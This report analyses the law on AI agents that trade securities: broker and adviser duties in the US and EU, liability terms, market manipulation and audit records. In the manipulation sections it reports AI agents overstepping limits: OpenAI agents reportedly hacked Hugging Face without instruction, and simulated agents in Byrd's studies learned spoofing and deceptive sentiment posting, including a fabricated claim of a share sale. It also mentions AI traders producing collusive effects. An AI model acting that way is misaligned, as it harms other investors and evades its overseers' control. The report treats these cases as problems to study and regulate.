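
If a built-in agent's suggestions are recommendations, the broker has to be able to justify them. Debevoise warns that this will be difficult when a model can't show why it chose one share over another, and that "GenAI made me do it" is no defence. Having staff check each suggestion may not be practical, because a short-term trade could lose its value during the review.

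Rule 3260 would be even harder to apply to an agent that trades alone. A language model isn't a "stated individual", and FINRA once proposed wording that would have required authorisation of "a named natural person". The duty to approve each order would also require many staff. If 150,000 accounts each produced two discretionary orders a day and a person spent 30 seconds on each order, approval would take 2,500 hours a day, or about 313 full-time staff.

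The broker's responsibility is clearest when its agent comes with a ready-made strategy, because the broker has then chosen the investments. Suppose a broker's app has an "AI leaders" button that makes the agent buy shares in ten companies selected by the broker's staff, then adjust the holdings every week. If the client approves each order, the trades look like recommendations from the broker. If the agent trades without that approval, the service is close to discretionary management. Robinhood already sells managed portfolios, through a separate company registered with the SEC as an investment adviser.

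Robinhood's built-in agents don't go quite that far. Robinhood advertises them as ready to scan the market and trade, with "agent apps" that add data and specialised tools. The employee agreement also mentions add-on packs, which Robinhood must approve and may contain instructions that affect the agent's behaviour. The decision remains the client's if a pack supplies price data, but not if it instructs the agent to hold ten particular companies.

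SEC staff drew a similar distinction on 13 April 2026 in a statement on crypto trading interfaces. According to Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026), an interface may not count as a broker if users control the terms of each transaction, even if it charges them per trade. Steering users raises the risk that it will. McDermott's *SEC broker-dealer registration for crypto interfaces* explains that an interface covered by the statement cannot suggest that one route for a trade has the "best price" or is the "most reliable", because such a ranking can amount to discretion built into the software.

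That statement doesn't cover ordinary shares, and it concerns who must register as a broker. Robinhood's brokerage companies have already registered, so it matters more for AI developers. If calling a route "most reliable" can count as steering, telling someone which company's shares to buy is a much stronger case.

### How one click changes the licence in Europe

EU law uses a simpler test based on whether the client has to act before each trade. ESMA's *MiFID Questions and Answers* (2012) describes a website that lists people who publish trading signals. A client picks a publisher, and the website turns each of that publisher's signals into an order without asking the client again. ESMA concluded that the website needs authorisation for portfolio management, the EU term for managing a client's investments at the manager's discretion. The website exercises discretion by executing the signals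 automatically, even though someone else produces them.

ESMA added that the service is still portfolio management if the client sets the amount to invest or the most they are prepared to lose. The cash cap on an agent account therefore wouldn't make its trades self-directed. Arguing that the client chose the agent wouldn't help a broker either, since the client ESMA described had chosen the signal provider.

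If the client must confirm each signal first, the service is not portfolio management. It may be investment advice or just order handling. The definition of advice is fairly broad. According to Mondaq, a recommendation can be implicit or indirect under ESMA's guidance.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Copy Trading* (2023) applies the same reasoning to services that let clients copy another investor's trades. The briefing, which isn't binding, treats a click on an "autocopy" button as the client's mandate to trade. It also rules out some weaker forms of approval:

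- If a client has a time limit to reject a trade and the trade goes ahead when they do nothing, the firm is providing portfolio management.
- A bulk approval given in advance, which ESMA compares to a blank cheque, doesn't count as approving each trade.
- A stop-loss limit doesn't count either.

An approval setting in a broker's own agent could therefore change the licence the broker needs, because EU law licenses firms by the service they provide. With approvals on, the agent proposes buying $2,000 of chip shares, and the client confirms the purchase. If the same model can make that purchase at the same price without approval, the broker is managing a portfolio, because the decision has moved from the client to the firm.

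The broker's duties also depend on how the service is classified. A portfolio manager must assess whether its trades suit the client, send regular reports and keep the trades within the mandate. A firm that gives advice must also assess suitability, while one that only executes orders may have to do a lighter "appropriateness" check. TradeInformer's *ESMA is mad about copy trading* reported that most brokers offering automatic copying had no portfolio management licence and outsourced that part of the service. In April 2025, ESMA's *Autotrading* extended the same classification to crypto-assets.

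The law may give a client's approval click more weight than its practical value justifies. A client who approves 40 draft trades without reading them has legally made 40 decisions, and the broker may have weaker duties to that client than if it had never asked for approval. In the experiments described earlier, people often approved actions they should have refused.

A client can also make the decision without clicking to approve each trade. In ESMA's other example of a client's own decision, the client sets the precise market conditions for each trade, such as buying a particular investment when its price reaches a given level. "Sell my 50 shares if they fall to $85" fits this example, but "manage my AI leaders watchlist" doesn't.

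Both ESMA texts predate brokers' MCP connections, and their examples support different conclusions about outside agents. If a client finds an idea on social media and sends the order themselves, the broker is probably only executing it. But if one firm collects signals and automatically sends the resulting orders to a second firm, the first is managing a portfolio and the second is executing orders. An AI company whose agent trades under a standing authorisation resembles the first firm, so the AI company, rather than the broker, might need a portfolio management licence. If the agent is just software that the client operates, perhaps nobody needs that licence.

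A broker that supplies the agent has a weaker argument that the trade was the client's own decision. ESMA considers it "highly unlikely" that a firm is only executing orders when it is the sole provider of a copy trading service and has a direct link to the traders its clients copy. A broker's link to its own agent is at least as close as that firm's link to the traders.

### The House letter and the SEC's response

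On 23 June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins how US law applies to these products. Foster and Sherman (2026) led the letter, which contained 13 questions, and requested written answers by 31 July. The published copy has seven names, and *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) adds an eighth, Brittany Pettersen.

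The members' central question was whether a client's decision to use a third-party agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker of its duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents would have to act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts. They also asked whether the SEC had formally approved any of the launches, whether it had required safeguards such as trade approvals, and whether Congress needed to pass new laws.

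Foster and Sherman were concerned that brokers described agents as third-party tools, which left it unclear how existing protections applied. They also warned that a model's training data could favour certain companies or products. They urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, which it had withdrawn in 2025.

The SEC had published no reply to the letter by 13 August, according to the personal blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), and none seems to have appeared since. The post points out that the letter came from members of the minority party, whose requests agencies often answer late or not at all.

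Atkins had already partly addressed this in May, when he said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that a firm must answer for "the outcomes of the tools" it deploys and tell investors how it uses them. He also ruled out dictating which models firms must use. A firm's responsibility for its tools plainly covers an agent that a broker builds into its app. But as elmerdata.ai observes, it isn't clear who has "deployed" an agent when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the client connects the two.

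The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reported in October that the SEC's investment management director had since told advisers not to wait for AI guidance. A firm that knows it is an adviser can act on this, but it doesn't help a broker work out whether its AI agent has made it an adviser.

### Testing the two arguments

Brokers argue that the trades are the client's own because the client chose the agent and the strategy. Critics argue that the platform should be responsible for what the tool suggests, since it selects and designs the tool and profits from it. No regulator has ruled on these exact cases, so the table gives the most likely reading of US law and ESMA's guidance for each of the four arrangements.

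| Arrangement | Likely status in the US | Likely status under ESMA's guidance | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside agent, client approves each order | Self-directed | The broker executes orders | The broker supplies stock picks to the agent |
| Outside agent with standing authorisation | Self-directed for the broker; the AI company may be an adviser | Possibly portfolio management by the AI company | How much the mandate leaves to the agent |
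| Broker's own agent | Any of the three, depending on the request | Advice or execution with approvals on; usually portfolio management with them off | The client asks the agent to choose the investment |
| Broker's own agent with a ready-made strategy | Recommended with approvals on; close to discretionary with them off | Probably advice with approvals on; portfolio management with them off | The client replaces the strategy with precise rules of their own |

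The brokers' argument works well when the client approves an outside agent's orders, but as a general rule it would excuse too much. People also choose their human advisers and agree a strategy with them, and those advisers still owe them duties. With a ready-made strategy, the client may do little more than press a button.

The critics' argument can also go too far, because brokers design and profit from order tickets, price charts and stop orders, none of which is a recommendation in itself. An agent differs from these tools because it can name the investment. The case for holding the broker responsible is strongest when the broker's own agent does that using the client's data. The broker's profit matters mainly as a conflict of interest, for example if it earns more when clients trade often and its agent keeps suggesting trades.

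The critics also have a point about outside agents. A broker that gives them access to its accounts makes the trading possible, and the client may have no registered adviser. But Regulation Best Interest applies to recommendations, and a broker could hardly justify a suggestion it never saw. If Congress or the SEC wants someone to owe a duty of care for those suggestions, the AI company is the more natural choice, because it can change how the model gives them.

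A broker could try to keep its own agent's trades self-directed by limiting the agent's answers. If a client asks which carmaker's shares to buy, the agent could compare all the carmakers on price, debt and profits without recommending one. The client would then have to choose, but could also connect an outside agent that gives a direct answer.

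## Who bears the loss and who answers for market abuse

If a trade counts as the client's own decision, the client normally bears the loss, and brokers' contracts also make the client bear losses from almost anything an agent does. In August 2026, Finder compared the published terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Clients of tastytrade are responsible for all orders from their accounts, including any "automated or unattended trading".

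### What Robinhood and Interactive Brokers put in their terms

The table compares Robinhood's terms with those of Interactive Brokers. Some of Robinhood's terms come from its test agreement for employees. Interactive Brokers' terms on finality come from an undated copy of its *Essential Legal Terms for your IB account*, for clients of its Irish company, and from similar terms it wrote for its Luxembourg company.

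| Subject | Robinhood | Interactive Brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended orders | Clients "assume all risk" for trades an agent executes | Clients are responsible for every order from the account, though AI "may submit unintended orders" |
| Monitoring | Clients review activity, watch positions and make sure the agent works as intended | Clients review each instruction in standard mode and remain responsible for all trading in autonomous mode |
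| Finality | Autonomous trades are "final and binding" (test agreement) | Clients must accept executions consistent with their orders, unless an exchange later cancels the trade |
| Broker's own liability | None for losses from an agent's decisions | None for decisions that rely on AI output, or for system and network failures (Luxembourg terms) |

Interactive Brokers' wording on finality gives clients less protection than it seems to. If a client ordered a sale of 100 shares and the broker sold 1,000, the client wouldn't have to accept the extra 900. But if an AI agent placed the order for 1,000, the execution is consistent with the order, even if the client told the agent to sell only 100.

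Robinhood makes testers responsible even for trades placed while its Trade Approvals setting is unavailable or not working. That may be reasonable for employees who volunteer to try unfinished software. A customer who had turned approvals on would have a much better argument against bearing the loss if Robinhood ignored the setting, because Robinhood would have traded without the permission it had promised to seek.

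Brokers made clients bear software risk long before they connected AI agents. Interactive Brokers' *IB LLC Margin Account Agreement* (2023) requires clients who use the broker's algorithmic order types to understand how they work, and lists design flaws and rapid losses among the risks. Clients can at least look up the rules these order types follow, which they can't do for a language model's next decision.

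The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) doesn't cover an AI agent's bad purchase, though clients sometimes assume it does. SIPC protects up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a US broker fails and assets go missing. Finder points out that a bad purchase in a solvent broker's account isn't a missing asset.

The AI company's terms also make it harder for a client to recover losses. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. On a $20 monthly plan, that comes to $240. Its usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including financial activities, so a client who turned approvals off might also have broken those policies.

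In 2024, Anthropic's consumer terms barred people from relying on Claude to buy or sell securities, because Anthropic wasn't a registered broker or adviser. Developers revise their terms often, so a client should check the current version. A company that lists a brokerage connector in its directory would have trouble persuading an arbitrator that customers should never have used it to trade.

### What can limit those terms

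Robinhood's exclusions apply only "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law". Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules or FINRA's rules. A broker whose own agent makes recommendations therefore can't use its terms to avoid its obligations under Regulation Best Interest. The Investment Advisers Act has a similar provision, which could matter for Coinbase Advisor. Coinbase has registered that service as an investment adviser with fiduciary duties, yet Finder reports that the service's customers still assume full responsibility for their trading.

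A duty the broker can't waive doesn't always give the client a right to compensation. US courts generally don't let customers sue directly for a breach of FINRA's rules, and the SEC didn't intend Regulation Best Interest to create a new right to sue. A client usually has to claim negligence or breach of contract and use the rule as evidence of what a careful broker would do.

Negligence is hard to prove when the broker only failed to monitor the account. In *de Kwiatkowski v. Bear Stearns* (2002), a federal appeals court overturned an award of more than $100 million to a currency trader because a broker generally has no continuing duty to monitor an account in which the client makes the decisions. A client has a stronger case if the broker's own software caused the loss. In *Batchelar v. Interactive Brokers* (2018), the same court revived a claim that the broker had negligently designed the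 program that automatically sells a client's holdings when the client lacks enough money to support their borrowing, but it did not decide whether the broker was at fault. Many US states also refuse to enforce contract terms that excuse a company's own fraud or gross negligence.

Agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, offers clients less protection than the name "AI agent" might suggest. If a human assistant told to sell 100 shares sold 1,000, the client could argue that the assistant had no authority to sell the other 900. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so an AI agent's mistake is more like the client's own typing error. Whether a human or a program made the mistake, the broker would probably win if the order arrived through a connection the client had authorised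 and nothing about it looked wrong.

Nearly every US state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a binding contract even if no person reviews the result. The Act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's automated system, but only if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. An approval screen gives them that chance, so it protects the broker as well as the client.

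Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades between two automated systems in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's crypto exchange, other customers' accounts paid B2C2, a trading firm, about 250 times the market price for a cryptocurrency. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. The court held that the reversal breached Quoine's own terms, under which completed trades were irreversible, so a finality clause can bind the platform that wrote it.

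Quoine also argued that a mistake made the trades void. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended to decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. That works for a program with fixed rules, but when a language model turns an order for 100 shares into one for 1,000, no programmer has written a rule that makes it do so.

Consumer law is stronger in Europe. According to Interactive Brokers' *MiFID Categorisation*, the FCA's rules give firms less freedom to exclude liability to retail clients than to professional ones. UK and EU law also makes unfair terms in standard contracts unenforceable against consumers. The EU's new product liability law, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as money lost on a bad trade. It provides compensation for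 injury, damaged property and lost data.

In the US, brokers' customer agreements usually require disputes to go to arbitration, mostly in a forum run by FINRA. Robinhood's test agreement does the same by referring to the arbitration clause in its customer agreement. A single arbitrator normally decides a small claim, using only documents unless the client asks for a hearing. FINRA doesn't allow a broker's arbitration clause to limit what arbitrators can award, which gives clients an argument against some liability caps.

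But arbitration is slow to settle a new legal question. Arbitrators don't have to explain an award unless both sides ask them to, and the award doesn't bind arbitrators in other cases. If ten clients complained about the same mistake by the same agent, some might win and others lose, and later clients might not be able to find out why.

### One $4,000 loss under four sets of facts

Suppose a client who owns 1,500 shares asks an AI agent to sell 100. The agent drafts an order for 1,000, and the shares sell at $50 each. By the time the client notices, the price has risen to $54.40. Buying back the extra 900 shares costs $3,960 more than the client received for them. Fees and the spread add $40, bringing the total loss to $4,000.

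How quickly the client reacts affects any claim. If the client saw the notification when the price was $50.20 but waited, hoping the price would fall, the broker could argue that it is liable for at most $180 plus costs. A client who says nothing for weeks may appear to have accepted the trade. At Robinhood, complaining to the agent isn't enough, because the company's test agreement warns that the agent's chat doesn't record or forward complaints.

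**The client approved the order.** If an outside agent wrote the draft and the broker's ticket clearly showed 1,000 shares, the broker has a much stronger case than the client. Courts generally hold people to terms they accept, even if they didn't read them. The experiments described earlier suggest that many people would miss the extra zero, but that is a better reason to redesign the screen than to undo the sale. The client could win if the screen was wrong, for example if it showed 100 shares but the broker's system sent an order for 1,000. The law is more settled here than in the other three cases.

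If a client connected an outside agent and turned approval off, the broker still has the stronger case against the client. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) quotes Sophie Gerber, who runs an Australian regulatory reporting company, comparing letting an agent trade to placing the trade yourself. Gerber thinks it "very unlikely" that anyone could treat such trades as invalid under brokers' current terms.

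The client might have a better claim against the AI company, because its model changed the number. But under a liability cap like OpenAI's in 2024, a successful client might recover only $240 of the $4,000. The AI company could also argue that the client should have kept approvals on. Contracts settle the broker's position fairly well, but the AI company's position is much less settled.

**The broker's limit failed.** Suppose the client set a maximum of 500 shares per order in the broker's app, and the broker's software let the order for 1,000 through. The client now has the stronger claim, because the broker offered the limit as a protection and it didn't work. A working limit would have rejected the whole order, so the client could claim the full $4,000. The broker would cite its exclusion for system failures, and the client would argue that the exclusion shouldn't cover a safeguard the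 broker had promised. *Batchelar* shows that a claim about faulty broker software can get past an early attempt to dismiss it, but the result would depend heavily on the contract.

The client's claim is weaker if the failed limit was one the broker set to protect itself, such as a credit limit under Rule 15c3-5, because the client may not have known about it or relied on it.

**The broker supplied the agent.** A human broker who heard "sell 100" and sold 1,000 would normally have to cover the loss. It is unsettled whether a broker can avoid that responsibility by using software instead. Robinhood could blame the outside company's model, but Robinhood chose it.

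A small Canadian case favours the client. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 to a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind US arbitrators and concerned misleading information rather than a trade, but its reasoning fits a broker's own AI agent well.

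The client should therefore have a stronger claim against a broker that supplied the agent if approvals were off. If the client approved a ticket for 1,000 shares, both sides made a mistake, and an arbitrator might divide the loss. The broker could then try to recover its share from the model's developer under their contract. According to Adoni, the lawyer Christiana Aristidou expects responsibility in such cases to depend on who had control and who was able to prevent the harm.

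### The agent that gave away $250,000

A crypto transfer can be much harder to put right than a mistaken share sale. On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small crypto tip to a stranger on X. Finder reports that it instead sent everything it held, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own account. An OpenAI employee had built the bot, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", and it had been live for less than three days.

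The bot got nothing in return, whereas the client in the share example received $50,000 for the 1,000 shares and could buy most of them back. Nobody can normally reverse a confirmed transfer on a public blockchain, so the bot's owner would have to ask the recipient to return the money or sue for it. Suing would mean identifying the recipient, who might live abroad or have already spent the money.

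The broker and trading venue that handle a share trade can sometimes intervene. Exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly erroneous prices, and under Interactive Brokers' Irish terms, the client's trade is then cancelled too. This wouldn't help the client who sold too many shares, because the price was correct.

Brokers' AI connections generally don't let agents move money out of an account, which prevents mistaken transfers like Lobstar Wilde's. Crypto agents often need to move money out to do their job. A limit of $100 per transfer, enforced outside the model, would have protected Lobstar Wilde's owner better than the instruction to make no mistakes. In August, lawyers interviewed for *AI Agents Can Move Money* (Jaupi, 2026) still disagreed about who is responsible when a crypto agent makes a bad trade or loses a customer's funds.

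### Whose intent counts when an agent misleads the market

The parties to a contract can agree on who bears a loss, but not on who has broken the law. Suppose a client tells an AI agent to make as much money as it can. The agent repeatedly places large buy orders, cancels them once other traders have pushed the price up, and sells at the higher price. A person who did this deliberately would be spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade.

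According to Daeryun Law, Michael Coscia received the first federal criminal conviction for spoofing, and his appeal failed in 2017. Coscia used high-speed software, but a programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for, so the jury had evidence of his plan. In the example of the profit-seeking agent, the client planned only to make money.

US law on securities fraud usually requires scienter, an intent to deceive or, in many courts, extreme recklessness. LexBlog's *Agents at the gate* (2026) warns that scienter is harder to analyse when no individual formed the intent. The client never mentioned fake orders, the AI company may not know that this client trades, and the broker may see the pattern only after the agent has finished. If the broker warned the client what the agent was doing and the client left it running, the client could no longer claim ignorance.

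Robinhood's test agreement makes users responsible for manipulative trading by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". This clause could help Robinhood recover its costs, but it can't establish the intent that a fraud charge requires.

In September 2026, Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, raised the same problem in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human telling them to. He asked how regulators could respond to a similar incident in the securities markets, and whether anything could replace scienter when no person is behind a financial crime.

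Hall had laid the groundwork in a series of articles that summer, which Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) summarises. Hall argues that securities law attributes conduct to people and then judges their intent and control, and that an agent that makes its own plans over a long period breaks that link. The problem is especially direct for manipulation, which the law has always built around what Hall calls "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market" (quoted by Davis Polk). In the last article, according to Davis Polk, Hall calls for Congress to act promptly and contrasts this with the trial-and-error enforcement that regulators used for crypto.

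Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack hold OpenAI "responsible for the conduct of its agents", while OpenAI says the suit is without merit. A ruling could clarify when a developer is responsible for what its agents do, but it wouldn't necessarily settle whose intent counts in a fraud case.

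### Agents that learn to manipulate

Researchers have shown that trading software can discover manipulation without anyone asking for it. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) gave an agent in a simulated market the sole aim of maximising profit, and the agent found that spoofing was the best strategy. *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (Byrd, 2025) gave a related problem its name. In a pump and dump, someone promotes a share they own with false or exaggerated claims, then sells it at the inflated price.

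Earlier that year, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) described an experiment on how this could happen. About every 30 seconds, a trading agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive to be about the share in public, on a scale from −1 to 1. A language model turned the second choice into a social media post, and another automated trader bought or sold according to the mood of the posts it read.

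The trading agent had no information about what either number meant and learned only which choices raised the value of its portfolio. Once it could post, its average daily profit rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803, and it did better in seven of the nine securities tested. Byrd concludes that it had learned to steer the other trader through its posts. One post accused someone else of a pump and dump and cited a made-up sale of 10,000 shares.

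The 50% result is less certain than it looks. The other trader lost only about $2.50 more a day, so nearly all of the agent's extra $270 came from replayed historical orders, which couldn't adapt to its tactics. Byrd doesn't report testing whether the gain could be due to chance. If the 180 runs in each condition were independent, the standard error on the $270 difference would be about $200, based on the published spread of results. But runs on the same trading day have much in common, so a comparison matched by day might be more precise.

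*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) explains that software trained only on recorded prices can't learn to manipulate the market, because those prices don't respond to its orders. Byrd's agents learned in simulations that responded to their actions.

Most retail agents run on a language model that doesn't retrain itself after each trade, so Byrd's results don't transfer directly. But these agents can still misbehave unprompted, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it traded with itself in the *TradeGauntlet* experiment. Several agents could also harm a market together. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* describes research by Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou in which AI traders produced the effects of collusion without intending to collude.

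### Holding someone responsible without proving intent

One answer to Hall is that a regulator can punish a firm for poor supervision without proving what the agent intended. Aristidou told Adoni that "The AI did it" is no defence to inadequate surveillance. A broker that ignored its own alert about an agent's suspicious orders could be penalised even if nobody meant to mislead anyone.

This answer has a gap in the US, where the Exchange Act's main provision on failure to supervise, section 15(b)(4)(E), applies when a firm fails to supervise "another person" who commits a violation. A firm could argue that there was no violation without scienter, and that neither the client nor an outside agent was under its supervision. Regulators would probably rely instead on FINRA's supervision rule and Rule 15c3-5, because neither requires a violation by someone else.

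Supervision rules cover brokers, but an AI company that isn't a broker or adviser has no supervisory duties. If the broker had good surveillance that missed the pattern, perhaps nobody would be liable, even though other investors lost money. The 2020 paper on artificial intelligence and manipulation cites the legal scholar Scopino for a similar concern, that developers may escape US liability if they never intended their software to manipulate markets.

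EU and UK law avoids much of this difficulty. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, of which the UK has its own version, an order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Regulators can fine someone without proving that anyone meant to mislead, although criminal cases usually require intent. Regulators must still decide who placed the order, and the account holder is an obvious candidate. That could be harsh on a client who gave an innocent instruction and could not have foreseen what the agent would do.

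Legal scholars Gervais and Nay propose a way to apply legal rules that require intent to AI agents without treating AI as a person. As Jones Walker explains, a court would examine the agent's behaviour and decide whether to treat it as intentional for a particular rule. In the spoofing example, cancelling every large buy order just after selling would look intentional, while cancelling after unexpected news might not. A person or company would still bear the consequences, and the court would still have to choose between the client, the broker and the developer.

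Having a person approve each order might not prevent spoofing, because a single spoof order looks ordinary until the agent cancels it. Adoni reports that in June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden called human review unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading and pointed to kill switches and circuit breakers instead.

Developers can also train agents to avoid manipulation. In the 2023 experiment, Byrd built software that recognised spoofing and used it to change the agent's rewards. The agent stopped spoofing and remained profitable, though it earned less than it could have by spoofing. A company would find it much harder to argue that nobody was reckless if it knew its agent spoofed and left out such a safeguard to keep the extra profit.

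## Records of who decided what

Arbitrators, regulators and brokers' own staff often have to reconstruct a disputed trade months later. An ordinary order record shows what was traded, when, at what price and for which account. To reconstruct an AI agent's trade, they also need the client's request and everything the agent did between that request and the order.

### A sample record for one trade

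The client in the first example owns 90 shares at $200 in a $100,000 account and asks the agent to trim the holding to 10%. The agent could leave the cash out of the account's value and draft a sale of 56 shares. The client could then notice the error, change the quantity to 40 and submit the order. The table shows what a full record of this trade might contain, and who would hold each item if the client had connected an outside agent through the broker's MCP server.

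| Item | Sample entry | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Client's words | 10:02:11, "Trim my largest holding to 10% of the account" | Client and AI company |
| Mandate in force | No standing authorisation; client approves each order | Broker (the setting); client and AI company (any written strategy) |
| Model and version | Model name, version 4.1, default settings | AI company |
| Data the agent saw | 90 shares at $200; $20,000 in cash; $80,000 in shares | AI company; broker for the data it supplied |
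| Tool calls | 10:02:14 to 10:02:19: positions, balances, price, new instruction | Broker and AI company |
| Agent's stated reason | "Selling 56 shares brings the holding to 10%" | Client and AI company |
| Drafted instruction | Sell 56, limit $200, today only | Broker and AI company |
| Edit | 10:05:40, quantity changed from 56 to 40 | Broker, if it saves the original draft |
| Approval | 10:05:52, client's login, phone app | Broker |
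| Checks applied | Shares owned, order size, price: all passed | Broker |
| Order | 10:05:53, sell 40, limit $200 | Broker and venue |
| Fill | 10:41:07, 25 sold at $200; other 15 expired at the close | Broker and venue |

If the broker kept only the final order, its records would show a correct sale of 40 shares but not that the agent had misread the request. A broker that saves drafts and edits can count how often clients correct an agent and notice if the count jumps after a model update.

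If the client had submitted the 56 shares unchanged, only the original request would reveal the mistake, and the broker doesn't have it.

The agent's information about the account can also differ from the broker's. In this example, the agent drafted a sale of 56 shares and may calculate that 34 are left, but the client has 65. If the client later asks it to "sell the rest" and the agent uses its own figure, it will sell 31 too few. A reviewer can find this kind of error only by comparing the agent's log with the broker's statement.

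### What goes missing with an outside agent

The broker's server receives the name of each tool the agent calls and the details the agent fills in, but not the conversation. The draft in Inskip's test carried the label "Claude", which identifies the application but not the version of the model. If the agent read a news site before drafting the order, the broker has no record of it.

Robinhood promises that support staff will be able to see what a customer asked for, but its launch announcement doesn't explain how it would get the words the customer typed into Claude or ChatGPT. A broker could design its tools to require the agent to send the request with each order, but the agent would then be writing that part of the record and might pass on its own misreading.

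The AI company's copy of a conversation may not last. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both generally removed a consumer's deleted chats from their systems within about 30 days. US brokers, by contrast, must keep order records for at least three years, and FINRA's arbitration forum accepts claims up to six years after the event. A client who deletes old chats could destroy the best evidence for a claim without realising it. Exporting the conversation on the day of a bad trade is a sensible precaution, although the broker may question a copy that the client could have edited. The same is true of logs from an agent running on the client's own computer, which the client could also have edited.

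Even when every record survives, someone has to match the AI company's log to the broker's, and the two may use different clocks. The broker could make matching easier by giving each draft a reference number and returning it to the AI application, so that both logs contain it.

### What US records show

Neither of the main US order records has a place to show that an AI agent wrote an order or that a client approved it.

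The SEC's Rule 17a-3 requires brokers to keep a memorandum of every order, whether or not it is executed. The memorandum must show the order's terms, the account, the times the broker received the order and sent it for execution, the price, and any change or cancellation (*Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, eCFR, June 2026 text). It must also identify the employee responsible for the account, if there is one, and any other person who entered the order for the customer. If the customer entered the order electronically, the broker only has to note that. A broker that treats an outside AI agent as the client's tool would presumably make the same note whether the client submitted the order or the agent placed it overnight.

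Rule 17a-3 requires a mark on discretionary orders only if the broker or one of its associated persons exercised the discretion. If an outside agent picks ten companies for a client, the resulting orders therefore carry no mark. Whether orders from a broker's own agent need the mark depends on whether its trades are discretionary, which is unsettled. A broker that considers them self-directed won't mark them, so an examiner who searches the records for discretionary orders won't find them.

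The rule also covers "any other instruction" given or received to buy or sell a security. It's unclear whether that includes a draft the client deleted, since the broker received it but the client never gave it.

FINRA's *Notice to Members 01-80* explains that order tickets identify people because the SEC wanted regulators to find individuals who were breaking sales rules more efficiently. The same reasoning supports recording the AI application and model version, because a regulator could then find every order from a faulty update. Brokers wouldn't need to redesign the ticket, because FINRA already accepts a companion record as a way to identify who entered an order, and a similar record could hold the draft, the edits and the approval.

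A second SEC rule, 17a-4, governs how brokers store these records. Since January 2023, brokers that keep them electronically have had to use either storage that nobody can overwrite or an audit trail that can recreate anything changed or deleted. The rule also requires brokers to keep communications about their business. These may well include a customer's chat with the broker's built-in agent, but a chat with an outside agent isn't the broker's communication.

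The other main US record is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database that regulators use to follow orders in US shares and options across all markets. According to CAT, LLC's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), the record of a new share order has 47 fields. Several sound relevant but measure something else:

- "manualFlag" is true if the broker received or captured the order manually, so it would normally be false both for a client's tap and for an agent's order.
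- "solicitationFlag" concerns requests for quotes, and the specification rules out using it to show that a broker's representative suggested the trade.
- The handling code "ALG" means that the order came with instructions to use a trading algorithm. It describes how the broker should work the order and doesn't show who wrote it.
- The code "AIP" marks orders from an automated investment plan, which might fit a savings plan set up through an AI assistant but not most agents' trades.

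CAT's record begins when the broker receives or originates an order, so it doesn't cover drafts the client rejected. It would show the sale of 40 shares but not the original figure of 56.

Regulators could sometimes identify agents' orders indirectly. Each CAT record contains an account code, so a broker with separate agent accounts could tell regulators which codes belong to those accounts. This wouldn't work under Interactive Brokers' standard connection, where the client's orders and the agent's drafts go through the same account.

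Adding a flag for agents wouldn't be technically difficult. In October 2024, CAT, LLC published plans for a yes-or-no field to mark short sales that rely on an exception for market makers, and brokers had to report it from July 2025. An agent flag would be less reliable, because a broker may not be able to tell when an agent is operating the client's web browser.

The SEC proposed in November 2026 to take direct control of CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would continue to submit substantially the same data, so the proposal wouldn't itself add an agent flag. Anyone who wants one can ask for it in comments, which are due by 25 January 2027.

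### Algorithm codes in Europe and India

European trade reports can identify an algorithm, but mainly one that belongs to the firm. Under RTS 22, an EU standard adopted in 2016, investment firms report completed trades to their regulators. One field identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and another identifies the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade. The firm gives each algorithm its own code.

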